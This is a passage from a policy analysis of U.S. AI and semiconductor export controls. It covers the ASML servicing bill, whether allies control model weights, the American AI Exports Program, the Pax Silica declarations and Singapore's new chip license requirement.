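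Dutch ministers have campaigned openly against the bill. Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen said in Beijing on 25 November that his government aimed to stop it from passing. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called it "extremely unwise", according to People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026). The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, has also objected. Jetten intends to raise the bill with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

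By then the bill may be close to passage. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed, agreed in early December to attach it to the annual defense bill. Negotiators replaced an outright ban on servicing restricted machines with a requirement that companies such as ASML get American permission first.

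The bill's supporters have a fair complaint about servicing, because American companies gave up that business in 2022 and allies have had four years to catch up. But the bill would weaken the reward that helped persuade the Dutch to join. The Netherlands updated its control list and got back the right to license ASML's machines. If Congress can take that right away because the Dutch rules are still not strict enough, other governments have less reason to make the same bargain.

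There are also practical objections to a wider ban. ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, argues that it would speed up Chinese competition. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometer chips, which go into cars and household electronics, and its factories could not add capacity without new DUV machines. A lithography veteran who writes under a pseudonym told Hindustan Times that if ASML left, a Chinese rival would probably hire its local staff and take its machines apart to learn from them.

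### Would the method work for model weights?

BIS could easily copy the exemption by requiring a license to export the most advanced closed weights anywhere, then waiving it for countries that controlled the same weights themselves. The 2025 rule came close with License Exception AIA. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025) includes South Korea and Taiwan in the exception's partner list. But BIS chose those partners itself and did not ask them to add weights to their own control lists.

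Model weights mostly lack the conditions that helped with controls on chip tools. ASML is the only source of EUV machines, so the Dutch government's decision closed that market. Developers in many countries train capable models, and the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so an agreement among the United States, Japan and the Netherlands would not affect them. The strongest closed models come from a few American companies, which BIS can already regulate without allied help. Allies would matter mainly for copies stored on their territory, where they could inspect data centers and prosecute thieves.

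Physical machines also give governments more time to negotiate. ASML needs months to build and install a lithography machine, analysts can estimate how many China has, and each one needs maintenance for years. A file of weights can cross a border in hours and needs no servicing. Chinese factories used the months of negotiation to buy extra machines, and a buyer of weights could obtain everything it wanted in that time. Allies would have to agree on controls before a developer exported a model, when they would know least about what it could do.

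The license exemption for model weights would be worth more if the United States also controlled access to the models themselves. A Japanese bank that uses an American model online has little need for its weights, so the exemption is a weak incentive for Tokyo. The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models cut off access for everyone abroad. If it had exempted countries with matching safeguards, Japan and the United Kingdom would have had a strong reason to adopt those safeguards.

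### Do allies list model weights today?

None of the main candidates appears to control model weights by name. The evidence is best for the European Union, whose current list took effect on 20 November 2026, a day after BIS removed ECCN 4E091. AEB's *Check your material master* summarizes additions that include EUV lithography equipment, more types of chips and certain information-security libraries, but no model weights.

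EU members can also keep their own export control lists. Seven, including France, Germany and the Netherlands, have used them for emerging technologies, according to Hogan Lovells. Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) explains that the European Commission published a compilation of these lists in July 2026, and that members can require licenses for items on another member's list. One government could therefore start a European control on model weights without waiting for the other 26.

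The case is less certain for Japan, the United Kingdom, South Korea and Australia, because it rests on the absence of any known announcement. The United Kingdom recently added emerging technologies to its list, according to Baker McKenzie's *EU and UK update their respective dual-use export control lists*, and a future update could include weights. All four governments and the EU can already restrict unlisted items for certain weapons uses, which might cover a closed model's weights in some cases.

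If Japan or the Netherlands did add model weights to its controls, open models would probably stay uncontrolled, because Wassenaar's general notes exclude public-domain technology and software and members' lists generally follow those notes. The country would also get no U.S. exemption in return, because BIS no longer has a general license requirement for weights that it could waive.

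## Pax Silica and the promotion of American AI exports

The Trump administration also tries to attract partners by helping them buy American AI. The Commerce Department's American AI Exports Program markets packages of American chips, models and services to foreign buyers. Under Pax Silica, a State Department initiative, governments join non-binding declarations on AI supply chains. Partners have not promised to control model weights under either initiative.

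### What an export package contains

President Trump ordered the American AI Exports Program on 23 July 2025, and the Commerce Department launched it that October, according to Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Launches American AI Exports Program*. Companies could not apply until April 2026, when the department's International Trade Administration set out the terms in *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026). One stated aim of the program is to make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries.

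Each package must cover five layers, which officials call the "full stack".

| Layer | Examples | Main rule on suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware and infrastructure | Chips, servers, cloud services, networking | At least 51 percent U.S. content by value, though the department may accept less |
| Data | Data pipelines and labeling systems | No supplier from a "country of concern", a group that includes China |
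| Models | AI models and systems | Owner must be at least 51 percent American, with exceptions |
| Security | Protection for the models and systems | No supplier from a country of concern |
| Applications | Software for hospitals, farms, banks or government offices | No supplier from a country of concern |

*Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) describes one such package, from the business software company Salesforce. It runs on Salesforce's cloud and uses the company's Informatica software to manage data. Customers get AI agents that run on models from Salesforce or other companies. A foreign ministry that bought the package would use the models over a network and would probably never hold a copy of their weights.

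The hardware rule applies to U.S. content across the whole package. If a package includes $40 million of servers with 70 percent U.S. content and $20 million of Japanese networking equipment, its U.S. content is $28 million out of $60 million, or 47 percent. Replacing $3 million of the Japanese equipment with fully American equipment would raise the share to 52 percent. A package that falls short is not automatically disqualified, but the department may ask for changes.

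Companies apply as a consortium of any size. The leader, called the anchor member, must be an American company without a foreign parent. Foreign companies may join, but normally an American company must own the models. In exceptional cases the department will accept a foreign company as the model supplier or the main hardware supplier, but only in a package for that company's home country. For example, the French developer Mistral could supply the model in a package for France, but not in one for Germany.

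Open-weight models are easier to include. A package for any country can include a foreign open-weight model if an American company deploys, fine-tunes, secures and supports it. But the department will not accept open-weight models from Chinese developers, regardless of quality or price.

### Financing and results so far

Applicants can ask the department for federal help, including loans, loan guarantees, equity investment, political risk insurance and feasibility studies. The department promises priority referrals to the agencies that provide this help, and each agency then applies its own standards. Applicants whose packages are chosen may also get introductions to foreign officials and faster review of export licenses. The department guarantees neither the financing nor the licenses.

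Companies submitted 78 applications by the 30 June deadline, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). Commerce official David Fogel said in IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026) that this was three times what the department had expected. Officials also warned of staff shortages at Commerce and State. Under Commerce's timetable, complete applications filed on the last day should have received an answer by about 19 September, but the department did not announce its first choices until 16 November.

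The Commerce Department approved 33 packages led by 19 companies, including Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake, according to The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs*. Approval is not an export contract, and no sale through the program is publicly known. The department was due to open a second route on 30 November for companies pursuing a specific foreign deal, which need to supply only the layers that the customer wants.

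Direct deals between governments have produced more. In November, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) described an agreement allowing exports to Qatar of advanced American chips worth tens of billions of dollars. The United Arab Emirates had already obtained license-free access to chips for approved buyers.

Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, argue that the administration should use the program for economic statecraft rather than to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. The application rules partly support this aim by favoring markets where U.S. help could sway a buyer choosing between American and Chinese technology. But the department can approve a package for any market, and applicants need not name a buyer. Salesforce says its technology already supports government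 work in more than 30 countries. If its package leads to another sale in one of them, it will be hard to tell whether the program made a difference.

### Who belongs to Pax Silica

In December 2025 the State Department brought eight governments to Washington. Six of them (Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom) signed the Pax Silica Declaration with the United States, according to KBS World's *Pax Silica*. The Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates attended without signing but joined later.

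By November 2026 the declaration had 24 signatories, according to Open Magazine's *India Joins US-Led Declaration to Secure AI Supply Chains Amid China Competition*:

- in the Indo-Pacific, Australia, India, Japan, the Philippines, Singapore and South Korea;
- in Europe, the European Union, Finland, Germany, Greece, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and the United Kingdom;
- in the Middle East and Central Asia, Israel, Kazakhstan, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates;
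- in the Americas, the United States, Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama.

Pax Silica is better placed than IPEF to discuss chips because it includes the Netherlands, home of the chip-equipment maker ASML, though Taiwan is not a signatory. It is weaker in Southeast Asia, where Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Vietnam belong to IPEF but have not signed the Pax Silica Declaration.

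The signatories of the Pax Silica declaration agreed to keep the AI industry supplied and to cooperate on minerals, semiconductors, data infrastructure and software. They also agreed to reduce dependencies that others could exploit and to protect private investment from dumping and overproduction. The declaration is not legally binding.

Most of the practical projects concern physical goods. In June 2026 the State Department announced Pax Pass, which would give members' AI-related cargo pre-approved, faster handling through Panama, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026).

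At the same event, on 25 June, 35 countries signed a separate declaration on AI opportunity. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who runs Pax Silica, said governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". Thirteen days earlier, the Commerce Department had cut off foreign access to Anthropic's two newest models.

### The agreement with India

India signed the Pax Silica Declaration on 20 February 2026. It also signed a joint statement with the United States on an "India-U.S. AI Opportunity Partnership", which India's foreign ministry describes as a bilateral addendum to the declaration, according to The Indian Express. The joint statement is a looser commitment than Malaysia's trade agreement, which would require Malaysia to match U.S. export controls.

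India has a more concrete interest in minerals. Late in 2025, Indian manufacturers ran short of rare earth magnets after China began requiring export licenses. India also imports all of its lithium, cobalt and nickel. In May 2026, India and the United States signed a framework on critical minerals that covers mining, processing, recycling and investment. They announced it without releasing the details.

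The partnership still marks a change in India's position. In January 2025, BIS left India off the list of countries whose companies could receive advanced chips and closed model weights without a license. Thirteen months later, the United States was inviting India into its main AI supply chain group.

### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026 ten members signed a further text, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) prints in full. The signatories were Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. Helberg expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign the following week, according to Open Magazine.

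The signatories called the protection of sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure a "shared endeavor". They resolved to set up working groups, and the State Department proposed five:

- policies that favor innovation;
- the use of AI in important industries;
- cooperation across the AI supply chain;
- "safe harbors" and supply chain security hubs;
- the security and resilience of AI.

The declaration does not mention AI models or their weights, but its definition of sensitive technologies could cover them. The definition includes software and knowledge "essential to SI supply chains" if their theft or acquisition by hostile actors would bring a meaningful military or intelligence advantage. It also includes technologies whose unauthorized transfer or misuse could seriously threaten the signatories' security.

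The weights of a powerful closed model would fit most of this. It would not matter whether they count as technology or software, which U.S. export law has never fully settled. It is less clear whether a finished model is essential to the supply chain or is a product of it. Open weights fit less well because anyone may download them, so they cannot be stolen, but the language on misuse might cover them.

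Even a definition that named weights would have little effect for now, because the signatories did not agree on a common control list, a license requirement or a deadline. They stressed cooperation in enforcing their "respective policies", so each government still decides what to control. The group on security and resilience would be the natural place to raise the subject of weights.

Some members see the declaration as protection against dependence. Israel's government promotes "Collaborative Sovereignty", in which members protect their technology together while relying less on outside suppliers (Israel National News, *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies*). China, which the declaration does not name, objected through its foreign ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, who warned against "exclusive groupings" (Tseng, 2026, *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign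 AI Supply Chain Pact*).

### Singapore signs and gets a new license requirement

BIS's announcement of the November rule on advanced chips is dated 15 November, the day Singapore signed the declaration. The rule requires a license for advanced chips going to Singapore and four other countries, unless the buyer is American. Singapore was the only one of the five in Pax Silica.

American officials have defended the rule but have not explained its timing. In its announcement, BIS wrote that the United States is committed to spreading American technology for legitimate purposes while keeping sensitive technology from uses that threaten its security. The timing may be partly because the State Department organized the declaration, while the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule.

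Helberg addressed the contradiction in a briefing on 1 December, according to The Straits Times' *US sees Singapore as setting the standard for AI data centres*. "Knowing where a chip is installed answers only half the question," he said, because Washington also needs to know who can use it from elsewhere. He promised that trustworthy companies would keep their access and said the United States wanted Singapore to set the standard for trusted AI data centers.

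His explanation fits the part of the rule on renting chips to Chinese companies, which applies to data centers in every country, but it fits the country list less well. A Singaporean bank that buys one server for its own fraud checks gives nobody remote access, yet its supplier needs a license. The case for the list has to rest on smuggling or on the difficulty of telling an honest buyer from a front company.

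Singapore avoided openly criticizing the measure. On 17 November two ministries said they were studying it and talking to affected companies, according to The Business Times' *Singapore to ‘carefully’ study new US advanced semiconductor export controls*. They added that Singapore does not condone companies that use their links with the country to evade other countries' export controls. The same day Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, spoke with BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler. The two agreed to follow up on ways to keep "trusted access" to American technology, according to CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements* (2026). Prime Minister Lawrence Wong has offered to help U.S. officials check companies in Singapore.

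The two governments have also been working on the case of Megaspeed, the Singapore data center company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. According to Teo's account in CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions*, Singapore began investigating in February 2025 and learned only around June that BIS was interested in the company too. Singapore then sought American help in checking what Megaspeed had declared about its servers. The American server maker Supermicro, which Singapore believes took part in the transactions, gave very little information.

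If her account is accurate, Singapore was investigating the most prominent suspected diversion on its territory well before BIS put the country on its list. That weakens any suggestion that its government tolerates smuggling, but it doesn't show that the risk is low, because restricted chips may have passed through Singapore even if its government opposed smuggling.

Treatment of other signatories also varied. The United Arab Emirates faces a license requirement under the November rule, except for transactions among preapproved parties, according to Holland & Knight. Qatar got its chip deal the same month. A signatory's access to chips seems to depend less on Pax Silica membership than on its government's arrangement with the Commerce Department.

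### Influence and dependence

Supporters of the exports program think that foreign customers will build on AI whether or not it is American, and that the United States gains if it is. William Kimmitt, the under secretary of commerce for international trade, tied continued American leadership in AI to exports to allies when he announced the call for applications (U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026)). Huawei is already expanding in Europe and Latin America, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft*.

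A country that chooses Huawei's servers will train its engineers on them and write software for them, which makes a later switch to Nvidia expensive. Switching from Nvidia to Huawei would be expensive for the same reason. American suppliers can also insist on security standards and close the accounts of customers who misuse a model. The program requires each package to include security measures that meet U.S. or comparable cybersecurity standards.

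This argument is strongest for chips and data centers, where a government makes a large purchase every few years and diplomatic help or a loan could decide it. It is weaker for models, because a developer in Manila can download a Chinese model for free in an afternoon without any official choosing between suppliers. American diplomats can do little about that. A free American model, such as Amazon's Ergo, competes with Chinese models more directly than diplomacy does.

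The difficulty of switching also worries buyers. According to National Law Review, French President Emmanuel Macron warned at the G7 summit in June that Washington's ability to cut off access overnight would harm American AI companies as well as the economies that rely on their products. The order on Anthropic's models had just shown that Washington could cut off even close allies with a private letter.

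The exports program does not address this concern. The department expressly declines to guarantee licenses, even for packages it promotes. The application rules do not require suppliers to offer a substitute model or give notice of a shutdown.

### What partners have done

Several governments are paying for alternatives. The European Union has funded large AI computing centers that it calls gigafactories, and India, Japan and South Korea have national programs. Much of this spending began before June 2026, so the cut-off does not fully explain it.

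None of these efforts has yet produced a leading model outside the United States and China. National Law Review reports that the two countries control roughly 90 percent of the computing power used to develop the most advanced AI. It also cites Stanford's AI Index, which counts 59 notable models from American organizations in 2025, 35 from Chinese ones, and no more than eight from any other country.

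Many national models therefore start from someone else's weights. American models are the base for more than a third of the national projects that build on open models. Two signatories of the San Francisco Declaration have instead built on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. The United Arab Emirates used it for K2 Think, and Singapore used it for its latest SEA-LION models. It is unclear whether an American export package could include SEA-LION, because the program bars open models from Chinese developers but does not address models that others derive from them.

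The National Law Review dismisses most of these projects as repackaging the same choice between Washington and Beijing. That is fair for legal risk and for future versions of a model. It is less fair for the danger of a sudden shutdown, because a government that holds a copy of the weights can keep running the model, so a partner's exposure depends on how it gets its model.

| Source of the model | Could Washington stop its use suddenly? | Other risks |
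|---|---|---|
| American closed model, used over a network | Yes | Price changes or withdrawal by the company |
| American open weights on the partner's servers | No, but it can restrict new chips | Later versions may stay private |
| Chinese open weights on the partner's servers | No, but it can restrict new chips | Beijing may delay new versions; possible security flaws or U.S. sanctions |
| The partner's own model, trained from scratch | No, but it can restrict new chips | High cost and weaker performance |

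The last three options all run mainly on Nvidia hardware, so chip rules affect even a country that owns its model. Singapore can run SEA-LION without anyone's permission, but its supplier needs a U.S. license to sell the country more of the advanced chips.

Using several suppliers reduces the risk more cheaply than training a national model. Singapore does this. Its national model is built on a Chinese one, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have recently announced new activities there, which Teo called "positive momentum". Having two American suppliers helps if BIS restricts one company, as it did in June, but not if it restricts all advanced American models.

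A partner could also ask an American developer to install a closed model on servers in the partner's country. BIS removed its control on weights in November, so exporting them to a friendly country would normally need no license. BIS could still block updates with a letter to the developer, but the copy already abroad would keep working unless the developer had built in a way to disable it. Developers may refuse such requests because every extra copy is another target for theft, and the exports program's rules do not require them to offer this kind of installation.
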